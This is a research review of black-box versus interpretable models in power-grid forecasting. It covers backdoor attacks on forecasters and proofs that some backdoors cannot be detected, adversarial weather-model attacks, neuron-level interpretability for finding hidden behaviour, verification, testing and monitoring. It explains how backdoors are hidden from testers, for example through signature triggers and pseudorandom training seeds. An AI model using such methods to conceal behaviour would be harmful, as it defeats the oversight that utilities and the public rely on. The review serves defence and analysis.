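In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed backdoors for models that forecast local renewable generation. Their attacker can alter the training data and see the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the program that uses its forecasts, but doesn't know the forecaster's design. When the attacker's trigger appears in recent readings, the model gives a forecast chosen to disrupt the local network. In three simulated tasks, these backdoors did more damage than earlier ones that aimed only at producing a chosen forecast. This result fits Kortmann and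 Cramer's finding about prices. The researchers also report that the backdoor was hard to detect.

One reported attack poisoned a linear regression by altering half of its training samples, which shows that a readable model can still learn from bad data. But readability gives engineers a better chance of seeing what the model has learned.

Checking batches of training data separately may not be enough either. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor once someone adds clean examples of the same kind.

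### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Engineers might hope that with enough testing they could find any backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that this hope fails in some cases. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in it, then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The proofs rest on three assumptions:

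- The attacker trains the model, or at least controls the random numbers used in training.
- The person testing the model has a realistic amount of computing time.
- Certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

One of their constructions works for any model, as long as the tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature or find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original.

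Their other construction stays undetectable even if the tester sees all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random starting numbers with numbers that only look random. Distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a problem believed to be computationally hard. The proof covers only certain networks with a single hidden layer, but for those networks, publishing everything about the finished model isn't enough to rule out a backdoor.

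Later work both weakens and strengthens this result. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the 2022 proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that a more general method depends on a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) notes that one of the 2022 backdoors for models whose weights can be read gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better.

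Bogdanov and colleagues then constructed a stronger backdoor for deep networks. It lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, which could make a dangerous case look harmless. Even a tester with unlimited computing time can detect it only slightly better than by guessing. But the backdoor requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that roughly preserve differences between inputs, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. Many forecasting models don't meet the first condition because training adjusts all their layers.

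Attackers who can only poison data have less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. An attacker can install one only if the training procedure learns from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and was impossible to reconstruct.

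However, the defender in this proof can see the weights and already has examples of triggers, whereas a utility might get its first example from the attack itself. Kaneko's result covers working out a backdoor's rule, but does not cover discovering that the backdoor exists.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly most of the time, but an attacker has corrupted some of its answers, including the one for 20 + 30. Instead of asking for that sum directly, you can pick a random number such as 7, ask the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, and then ask it to add the two answers, 27 + 23, to get 50. The attacker can't predict which questions you will ask. If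 you repeat this with other random numbers, the most common answer will almost certainly be right.

The method needs no access to the weights, so it works on an opaque or secret model. But the true answers must follow a simple pattern, because the defender has to know how to combine the answers to the random questions into the answer they want. The proofs cover relationships that are close to linear, close to a polynomial, or of a certain simple type that includes shallow decision trees.

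This limits the method's value as a defence of black boxes. If demand were close to a linear function of the inputs, engineers could fit a readable equation instead of buying an opaque model and cleaning up its answers. The method might still save them effort, because some versions need much less data or computing than training a new model. It does not help when a relationship is so complicated that only a large network can capture it.

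A more widely applicable defence adds random noise to the input several times and combines the results. The 2022 paper finds that this works only if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker will change the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it.

The claim that opacity helps attackers tamper with a model is therefore much better supported than the claim that it helps them fool one. An attacker can hide things in a large network that would be obvious in a short equation, and in some cases it has been proved that nobody can find them. The strongest proofs assume a dishonest trainer, though, so a utility that trains its own models on records it can trust faces a much smaller risk.

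### Whether secrecy protects a model

Security engineers often follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which is to assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key. A utility can replace a leaked key much more easily than its grid, so a leaked map of the grid's connections could remain useful to an attacker for years. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) argues that hardening a model once is generally not enough, and recommends a moving-target defence, in which defenders keep changing parts of the system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date.

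Hiding a model's weights may not protect it much. In Chen, Tan and Zhang's tests on one of their networks, an attacker who could only query the model caused about as much forecast error as one who knew all the weights. A copy of the training data was nearly as useful to an attacker. A utility that keeps its weights secret can therefore still be vulnerable if it lets outsiders query the model or leaves its old records unprotected.

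Researchers disagree about how much access to assume an attacker has. They call an attack "black-box" when the attacker doesn't know how the model works, so even an attack on the demand equation would be black-box if the attacker didn't know the equation. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) notes that utilities increasingly run forecasts on cloud platforms, which attackers may be able to query without breaking into the utility's own network. *QSTAformer* (2025) leaves out black-box attacks because it considers them a limited threat to power systems. According to *HKD-ACPA* (2026), most studies assume the attacker either knows the model fully or can query it repeatedly. It instead considers an attacker who has only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, which is probably closer to what an intruder would get from one compromised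 substation.

The best argument for secrecy comes from weather forecasting, where developers commonly publish their models. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's GenCast with full knowledge of its weights. By changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, roughly one satellite's share, they could make it forecast hurricanes, heatwaves and heavy rain that weren't coming. They could also hide real dangers, and in one test they altered the forecast for Hurricane Katrina in 2005 so that the storm appeared to miss New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, detection caught fewer than 3.1% of the changes. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of such models unless forecasters can fully trust the data.

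The real threat may be smaller than in Imgrund and colleagues' test. They altered the finished map of current weather that GenCast receives, but someone who controlled a satellite would have to get false readings through the process that blends them with data from many other sources. The study also doesn't show whether a physics-based model would resist the same changes. Public weights help defenders too, since independent researchers can look for a weakness before weather services depend on the model.

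Explanations can also give information away. Paul and colleagues list information leakage and model theft among the risks of explainable AI, but they don't measure either. For example, if an explanation of a forecast from the demand equation attributes 6 GW of demand to ten degrees of cold, anyone who sees it can work out that the model adds 0.6 GW per degree. An attacker who could query the model would learn the same thing from two forecasts, so the leak matters most when outsiders can see the explanations but not use the model.

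A utility buying a model can ask the vendor for the weights under a confidentiality agreement, which would allow inspection without making the model public. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that an inspector with the weights can run every test available to someone without them, and more. The inspector might notice the signature-checking machinery in Goldwasser's more general backdoor. Inspection would not reveal the backdoor hidden in the random starting numbers, but the utility could supply those numbers and require proof that the trainer had used them.

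### Equipment with secret controls

The same conflict arises with grid equipment. Solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into the alternating current the grid uses. Engineers need to know how an inverter will react when the voltage suddenly drops, but its control settings are often a trade secret.

Researchers at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory found a way to simulate inverters without these details, according to the laboratory's *Research reveals hidden gifts of the ‘black box’ for modeling grid behavior*. They trained a deep network on examples of how the equipment responds to changes in power flow and sudden shifts in voltage. In tests on equipment from two vendors, the average error was below 5% over a range of operating conditions, and the model ran 10 to 20 times faster than conventional ones. The next step is a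 test on part of the grid run by Commonwealth Edison, a large US utility.

A neural network trained to imitate an inverter gives grid planners a useful model they might otherwise lack, but it replaces a secret model with an opaque one. The network learns only from the inverter's behaviour in the training examples, so it won't reproduce a fault or backdoor that those examples didn't trigger. Planners could then run thousands of reassuring simulations of a device that will fail on the real grid. Average error is also a poor measure of how well the network models the rare disturbances that matter most for security. Letting even a few trusted inspectors examine the real control code would be a better safeguard against hidden behaviour.

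The method also shows that trade secrecy may hide little about an inverter's behaviour. If researchers can copy that behaviour from the inverter's responses, a capable attacker who buys the same inverter might be able to as well.

### From experiments to real attacks

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations or altered copies of recorded data. The recorded control messages that Hoque and colleagues used are the closest to a working grid, but nobody attacked a model that a utility relied on. In most of the experiments, the attacker can also already alter the right readings or training records, whereas a real intruder would first have to gain that access.

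There seems to be no documented attack on a predictive model in working infrastructure. The real incidents that these researchers cite are ordinary intrusions. Shi and colleagues mention Industroyer, malware that abused the communication protocols of operational technology and caused a blackout in 2016. Hoque and colleagues cite the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016. An intruder who can already send commands to circuit breakers has little reason to corrupt a forecast instead, which would take longer. That may change if utilities protect their controls better or let models make more of the decisions.

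The lack of known cases is also weak evidence of safety, because a successful attack on a forecast could look like an ordinary bad forecast, and few organisations seem to be checking. Perfettibile, in *If AI is compromised, what fails next in critical energy operations?*, cites a report in which only 9% of energy organisations tested their AI with simulated attacks and 18% could trace where their training data came from. Perfettibile works for the data security company Kiteworks, which stands to benefit from such findings.

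## Whether interpretable models can match black boxes

Engineers can find a missing term or a tampered coefficient far more easily in a short equation than in a large network. If the equation predicted equally well, they would have little reason to use the network for anything important. Rudin thinks interpretable models usually do predict as well, and calls it a myth that a more readable model must be less accurate. Rudin, who had worked on health care, criminal justice, finance and energy reliability, reported in 2018 never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

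The claim covers only structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for temperature, cable age and number of past repairs. A photograph doesn't qualify, because one pixel means almost nothing by itself. Rudin argues that for well-prepared tables, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules.

### Many models for the same data

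The reasoning starts from something Breiman pointed out in *Statistical Modeling*: very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this after *Rashomon*, a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model f that satisfies

loss(f) ≤ lowest achievable loss + ε

where ε is the extra error that the builder will tolerate. If this set is large, Rudin argues, it probably includes at least one model that people can read.

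Suppose a utility wants to predict which of 100 old cables will fail within a year. A neural network gets 91 right. A rule that predicts failure for cables over 40 years old gets 90 right, and one that predicts failure for cables with three or more repairs gets 89. With only 100 cables, luck typically shifts such a score by about 3, so the utility has no good evidence that the network is best and can choose one of the rules instead.

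This makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. The set tends to be large when outcomes are partly random, as cable failures are, because no model can predict the random part. But whether a photograph shows a husky is hardly random. The best networks are nearly always right, and there may be no short formula that comes close to their accuracy.

Two models in the set can also disagree about conditions the data don't cover, as a straight-line demand equation and a random forest do at −15 °C, and test scores can't show which one to use.

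### New York's cables and manholes

Rudin's best example is the New York project, which aimed to predict cable failures and manhole events such as fires and explosions. The team had free-text repair tickets, the results of a new manhole inspection programme, and the old cable accounts. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms the team tried differed by at most 1% in performance. The team also found problems in the data by interpreting its models, and fixing those problems helped much more than changing the algorithm. The most accurate models the team found were sparse, meaning they used only a few inputs.

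This evidence is rare in that it comes from a working grid. But it is Rudin's own account, and the project began before deep learning became popular. A team could also use an interpretable model to clean the data and then train a black box on the cleaned data.

Rudin's other main example is COMPAS, the secret score that US courts use. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately. This shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it is weaker evidence about complexity, since COMPAS may be a short formula too. Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning methods did about as well as readable ones at the same task.

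### Scores on tabular data

The idea that simple models predict nearly as well as complex ones is older than deep learning. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found more than 15 years earlier that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

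The leading readable method today is probably the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It is a generalised additive model (GAM), a sum of curves like EDF's, with extra terms for some pairs of inputs. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared it with two popular boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, on 24 real datasets about credit, health, marketing and prices. The average AUC was 0.9080 for the EBM, 0.9094 for LightGBM and 0.9079 for XGBoost.

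A study of heart disease surveys, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), had a similar result. The EBM reached 0.8430, and the best opaque model, a neural network called TabICL, reached 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

The accuracy gap between interpretable models and black boxes is sometimes larger. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM reached 0.900, a difference the paper calls "a real accuracy cost". It recommends keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards, because explanations recovered most of what the GAM would have shown. However, the explanations get worse when inputs depend on one another, as temperature, season and daylight do in a load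 forecast.

The largest comparison is less favourable to Rudin. TabArena is a public benchmark that rates models on 51 datasets. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) gives the ratings of 99 methods as of October 2026. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, on average.

| Model | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
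|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 988 | 33.8% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4.4% |

The EBM beat the random forest, so opaque models aren't always more accurate. But these ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, and Kumo-Tabular would beat it on about 98%. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, which may be part of the reason the EBM looked so much better in Krishnamoorthy's averages. The percentages in the last column are relative reductions in error, which can make small differences sound large. For example, raising the AUC from 0.900 to 0.917 cuts the error by 17%, from 0.100 to 0.083.

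Kumo-Tabular is a tabular foundation model, a network trained in advance on a huge number of tables. It predicts from a new table by taking the known rows as examples, without further training. Such models have quickly widened the gap. A leading neural network was 277 points ahead of the EBM when *TabArena* (2025) came out, and Kumo-Tabular is now 703 points ahead. Rudin's thesis therefore holds up fairly well against the black boxes of 2018 but less well against those of 2026. But the new models have a weakness that matters for infrastructure. According to *TabAbax*, example rows that are corrupted, mislabelled or drawn from different conditions can silently degrade the predictions.

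The EBM is also harder to read than one might expect of an interpretable model. On the real datasets, Krishnamoorthy counted an average of 2,278 table cells in the EBMs and 3,051 endpoints in LightGBM's trees. This comparison slightly overstates how hard the EBM is to read, because hundreds of cells can form one curve that a person can read at a glance. Models with only 130 to 140 parts had an AUC of about 0.90, so making the models much smaller lowered AUC by roughly 0.01 on these datasets.

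### Electricity forecasts

Tests on electricity demand are fewer, and good recent comparisons for prices or equipment failures are even harder to find. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) used seven years of a grid's records to forecast daily peak demand. The average error was 6.5% for LightGBM, 7.1% for a random forest and 8.0% for linear regression. Linear regression fits only straight-line relationships, so a GAM, which can fit curves, might have closed some of the gap.

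LoadKAN, from *Interpretable Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Feature-Isolated Temporal Attention Mechanism for Electricity Load Forecasting* (2026), comes closer. It forecasts daily demand up to three days ahead in three US markets. In California, its average error was 1.94%, compared with 1.81% for the best opaque model. Its output is a sum of curves that engineers can plot. But a separate small network first condenses the past week of each input into a single number, and the curves show the effect of that number, so an engineer can't read from them how five degrees of extra cold would change demand.

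Other studies make the black box look good by comparing it with a weak baseline. In *Load Forecasting in the Era of Smart Grids* (2025), a neural network had an average error of 1.74%, compared with 4.03% for the baseline, ARIMA. But ARIMA also did much worse than EDF's readable additive model in France before the lockdown, so this result is weak evidence of how neural networks compare with the best readable models.

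### What it costs to refuse the better forecast

Small differences in accuracy can affect safety. Suppose a network's forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 GW, and a grid keeps 3 GW in reserve. Demand will exceed the forecast by more than the reserve in about 12 hours a year. If a readable model's errors are 7% larger, as LoadKAN's were in California, this rises to about 22 hours, and if they are 20% larger, to about 54.

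Operators could return to 12 hours by holding 3.6 GW in reserve instead of 3, so a grid can often compensate for using a readable model by buying more reserve. A doctor who gives up a more accurate cancer test has no similar way to compensate, and some patients will die of tumours that the test would have caught. The calculation covers only ordinary errors. If the network has an unnoticed flat limit, one cold spell could cost more than years of slightly better forecasts have saved.

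When data isn't in tables, the alternative to an opaque model is often a much worse one. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that builders can make these networks somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy. For example, a network can classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored pictures. People can then see the matches, but the weights that determine which parts count as similar are still opaque.

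No interpretable model is known to come near AlphaFold at predicting protein structures, even after allowing for leaked test answers. In weather forecasting, the main rivals to neural networks are physics simulations, which nobody can fully follow either. AI forecasts of tropical cyclones have been as accurate as forecasts other models made a day later, which could give people an extra day to evacuate. Refusing to use them because they are opaque would be hard to defend, particularly since forecasters can run the physics models as well.

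### Additive models, formulas and built-in physics

The US Department of Energy's 2019 workshop report *Basic Research Needs for Scientific Machine Learning* called for methods that are interpretable, robust and domain-aware, meaning that they use existing scientific knowledge of a subject. Several kinds of model are designed to have some of these properties without giving up much accuracy.

GAMs are the most established of them on power grids. Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, note that forecasters have used them for electricity demand for two decades. The general form is

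demand = f₁(temperature) + f₂(time of year) + f₃(day of the week) + …

where each f is a curve. Choosing the terms takes a lot of expert work, so Das and colleagues, most of them at EDF, had a program search for good formulas. It scores each formula by its error plus a penalty for complexity, and never uses the same input in two terms, which keeps the result readable.

A plain sum of curves misses combined effects. In the earlier example, the cold and the weekday together raised the forecast by 2 GW more than the sum of their separate effects, so the best sum of two effects is wrong by 0.5 GW on all four kinds of day (cold or not, weekday or not). Adding a term for the pair fixes this, but ten inputs have 45 possible pairs.

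Black boxes aren't always better at capturing combined effects. Krishnamoorthy built an artificial dataset in which two pairs of inputs, among 100 inputs in total, mattered only in combination. A readable method that he designed to look for such pairs reached an AUC of 0.960 and the EBM reached 0.956, while LightGBM, a black box, reached 0.870. When the answer depended on groups of three inputs, all the models, including the black boxes, did little better than guessing.

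The curves can also mislead. Suppose that in a utility's records each degree of cooling always comes with 12 minutes less daylight. A GAM that adds 0.6 GW per degree will fit exactly as well as one that adds 0.3 GW per degree and 1.5 GW per hour of lost daylight. Both are readable and in the Rashomon set, but they predict different demand for a freezing day in May, when the cold comes with long daylight.

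Symbolic regression, the computer search for a short formula, gives the most readable result, but the formula can still be wrong, as with the false laws of gravity. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Symbolic regression and EBMs were best at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes. Methods that produce only very compact models took much longer to train.

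Physics-informed networks follow a different approach. Builders add a known equation to the training goal:

loss = average error on the data + λ × (how badly the outputs violate the equation)

The number λ sets how much the equation counts. The penalty can keep a network's predictions plausible where data are scarce, and it makes the network domain-aware, but the weights are no easier to interpret. It discourages violations at the points checked in training and doesn't rule them out elsewhere. If the equation is wrong or incomplete, the network learns the mistake. Researchers can combine the two approaches. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) rewrites a GAM in a physics-informed framework and applies it to a competition in day-ahead load forecasting.

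The department's laboratories have not always pursued its three aims together. Oak Ridge used a deep network to imitate inverters whose internal workings are secret, and researchers at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory added explanations to boosted trees instead of trying an interpretable detector.

### Reading the neurons of a trained network

All of these methods assume that an ordinary trained network is unreadable, which some researchers now doubt. Researchers had long found that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together, so they usually trained a second model to separate them.

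In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately, and that another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new figures preliminary and the argument a working hypothesis.

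Other work suggests the same. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a language model's computations takes about as few neurons as it would units from a second model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a programme at Anthropic, found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

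Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that many interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead fish reacting to photographs. A good test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, applied this test to another Qwen model. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

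They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that people need to follow only a small part of the network at any moment. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. For each word or word fragment, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

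Readable neurons might help detect the backdoors that worry buyers of models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. A utility could make this comparison only if it had a clean original. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so.

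These studies cover language and image models, whose neurons often respond to things people have words for, such as the *Titanic* or a car. A neuron in a load forecaster might respond to a nameless mixture of pressure, humidity and last Tuesday's demand. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, the network as a whole could still be too complex to follow, as a random forest is even though each split tests a named variable.

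Most of the evidence also comes from fairly ordinary text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters (2026), asks for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has never seen. A grid operator needs similar tests on unfamiliar weather. Nobody seems to have used descriptions of neurons to predict whether a demand forecast will keep rising as the temperature drops below the coldest in the model's training data.

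## Keeping systems safe without opening the model

A utility that can't interpret a model's internal workings can still test what the model forecasts at extreme temperatures, such as −30 °C. It can also block dangerous commands and keep staff and conventional software ready to take over. People then trust the system because they have tested it, limited what it can do and arranged a backup, which is computational reliabilism in engineering practice. Similarly, a fuse protects a house from a faulty kettle even if nobody knows what is wrong with the kettle.

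People have to decide in advance what to test and where to set the limits, but if they don't know why a model works, they may not foresee how it will fail.

### Proving that an output stays within limits

A test shows what a model does with one set of inputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated range. Here is a network with a single neuron, h:

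h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h + 1

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and largest at 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. It is always positive, so h also lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the output y lies between 1.6 and 2.4. If the equipment can tolerate values up to 2.5, the network will never exceed that limit while its inputs stay in range. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require knowing what h stands for.

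Verifiers can repeat this calculation layer by layer in a larger network, but the bounds get looser. Suppose the output were x₁ − h instead. The method would combine the largest x₁ (1.1) with the smallest h (0.3) and conclude that the output might reach 0.8. But h is 0.3 only when x₁ is 0.9, so these two values can't occur together. The output equals x₂, which never exceeds 0.6.

A verifier would therefore fail at first to prove a limit of 0.7, even though the network is safe. It could then split the range of x₁ at 1.0 and treat each half separately. The method gives an upper bound of exactly 0.7 for both halves, which completes the proof. This strategy is called branch and bound. Verifiers often split by neuron instead, with one case where x₁ − x₂ is positive and another where it isn't. A network with 150 neurons has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of these cases, so the strategy works only if the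 verifier can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

### Proofs about power grids

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, presented what they believed was the first framework for verifying neural networks in power systems. Their networks classified the state of a grid as safe or unsafe. Safe mostly meant that the grid could lose any one of certain lines without overloading anything else. For a simulated grid with nine junctions, they trained a network with 150 neurons. Its four inputs were the outputs of two power stations and a wind farm, and one uncertain load. It classified 98.3% of test cases correctly.

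That score doesn't show an operator where the mistakes are, so they asked more specific questions. One was how much wind power the neural network would classify as safe. The maximum was 90.3% of the wind farm's capacity, while the true limit was 92.5%, so the network was slightly too cautious. To get this answer, they had to add the condition that supply must equal demand. Without it, the answer was 97.4%, because the verifier included states that the grid could never be in. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) later described a way to include a grid's physical equations in modern verifiers.

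When a proof fails, the verifier can produce an input that breaks the rule, which engineers can use to improve the model. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis found 1,152 misjudged inputs close to their training examples. After they added these to the training data, the accuracy of a pruned version of the network, with 80% of its weights set to zero, rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. Pruning also made verification much faster. For a grid with 162 junctions, the verifier completed one check on the pruned network in 22 seconds but had not completed it on the full network after 50 minutes.

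They write that a network with such guarantees is "no longer a black box". It is still one by the definition used here, because operators know what it will answer over a range of inputs but not why. Knowing what it will answer may be enough for safety, though.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, studied a harder task that operators face regularly, finding the cheapest power station settings that meet demand without breaking limits on voltages, line flows and the stations themselves. In the largest of their grids, which ranged from 57 to 793 junctions, a neural network could approximate the answer about 60,000 times faster than a conventional solver. The team trained some networks in the usual way and others with a penalty for the worst violations that a fast verifier couldn't rule out.

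They report that they verified all the operating limits for the first time at this scale. For each limit, the team proved a ceiling on how badly a network could break it, which doesn't guarantee that the network always obeys it. For line flows in the 57-junction grid the ceiling was zero, so the network can't overload a line there as long as demand stays in the range covered. In the 793-junction grid, they could prove only that voltages would never pass their limits by more than 35% of normal voltage. Grids usually keep voltages within 5% or 10% of normal, so this guarantee is weak.

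The penalty lowered the guaranteed ceiling on voltage violations from 5,300% to 35%. But in 5,000 ordinary test cases, the worst violation was 5% with the penalty and 1% without it. The true worst case for the network with the penalty lies between 5% and 35%, and Giraud and colleagues attribute much of this uncertainty to loose approximations and limited computing time.

This appears to be the largest grid for which anyone has checked every operating limit of such a network. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) reports tests on a grid with 1,354 junctions, but they used simplified equations and examined how far a network's answer could be from the best one. The power-flow problems in the annual competition for verification programs involved nine networks with 4,000 to 680,000 weights, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition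 (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026).

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of experts, concludes that existing methods can't feasibly be scaled to give meaningful safety guarantees for models with billions of weights, such as large language models. Some researchers are trying to make networks smaller instead. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (2026) calls verification a primary barrier to using networks on real grids, and looks for the narrowest network that can still perform the task.

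### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies only to the chosen range of inputs. Giraud and colleagues let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, so their guarantees don't apply if a cold spell pushes demand to 110%. Engineers can choose a wider range, but that makes the proof harder and usually weakens the guarantee. When the team narrowed the range for a simpler kind of network, which predicts only the power stations' settings, nearly all the upper bounds fell close to zero.

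A proof also covers only the stated property. In the 793-junction grid, the penalty improved the guarantees, but the network's solutions matched the demand at individual junctions less well (84.9% on average, down from 89.5%).

The right property is even harder to state for a demand forecast. Engineers could prove that the random forest never forecasts less than 20 GW or more than 80 GW, and perhaps that its forecast never falls as the weather gets colder. The forest that stays at 60 GW in a record cold spell would satisfy both conditions. To rule out that failure, engineers would have to require the forecast to rise by some minimum amount per degree, which assumes they already know how customers behave in such cold. Verification suits power flow better because engineers can use the laws of electricity to say exactly what a safe answer is, and no such laws exist for demand.

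Verification programs can be wrong too. Ladner and colleagues gave competitors 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. They also had to deal with rounding, because many verifiers treat computer arithmetic as exact, and a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of Vibecheck, the program that came second, over two months. When a verifier produces an input that breaks a limit, anyone can confirm it by running the network, but a claim that no such input exists is harder to check.

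*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) raises the more practical objection that a network's worst case is often orders of magnitude worse than its average. A utility that demanded a good worst-case guarantee might therefore reject a network that nearly always works well. The alternative named in the title is for the network to certify each answer. Checking a single answer is often easy. An engineer can put tonight's proposed power station settings into the standard equations and see whether any line would overload, without proving anything about other nights.

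### Testing before use

When engineers cannot produce a proof, they can still run stress tests, which are meant to make a model fail. They might try a temperature far below any on record, a broken sensor, or a windless holiday in January. Such tests can expose a flat limit or a shortcut. The National Academies describe drones that learned to race and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers changed the track slightly, human champions easily beat the drones, which revealed a weakness that more laps on the original track would not have exposed.

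Statistics also limit what testing can establish. If a model passes all n random tests, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is about one in 1,000. According to the National Academies, a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure.

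The National Academies contrast this requirement with the 97.0% accuracy of the best image classifier on a standard benchmark, and conclude that existing machine learning methods can't close the gap by themselves. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because mislabelling a photograph is rarely dangerous and engineers often state safety requirements per hour of operation. But the gap is so wide that the conclusion hardly depends on the exact comparison.

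The 3/n rule also assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests, so it offers no protection against distribution shift. It also does not protect against an attacker who plants a backdoor, because some backdoors are built so that no efficient test can find them.

### Monitoring during use

Some failures appear only after a model goes into service. Suppose the daily errors of an electricity demand forecast normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 GW. Households then install heat pumps, and the forecast becomes 1 GW too low on average. Operators could not detect this from a single day, because errors of that size are common. But if the errors are independent, their 16-day average normally has a standard deviation of only 0.25 GW, so an average error of 1 GW would be four standard deviations from zero.

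This kind of monitoring catches slow drift and would quickly have caught the change in French demand under lockdown. It can't prevent the first bad forecast after a sudden change. It also needs the right answers to compare with, so it is little help with an interconnection study.

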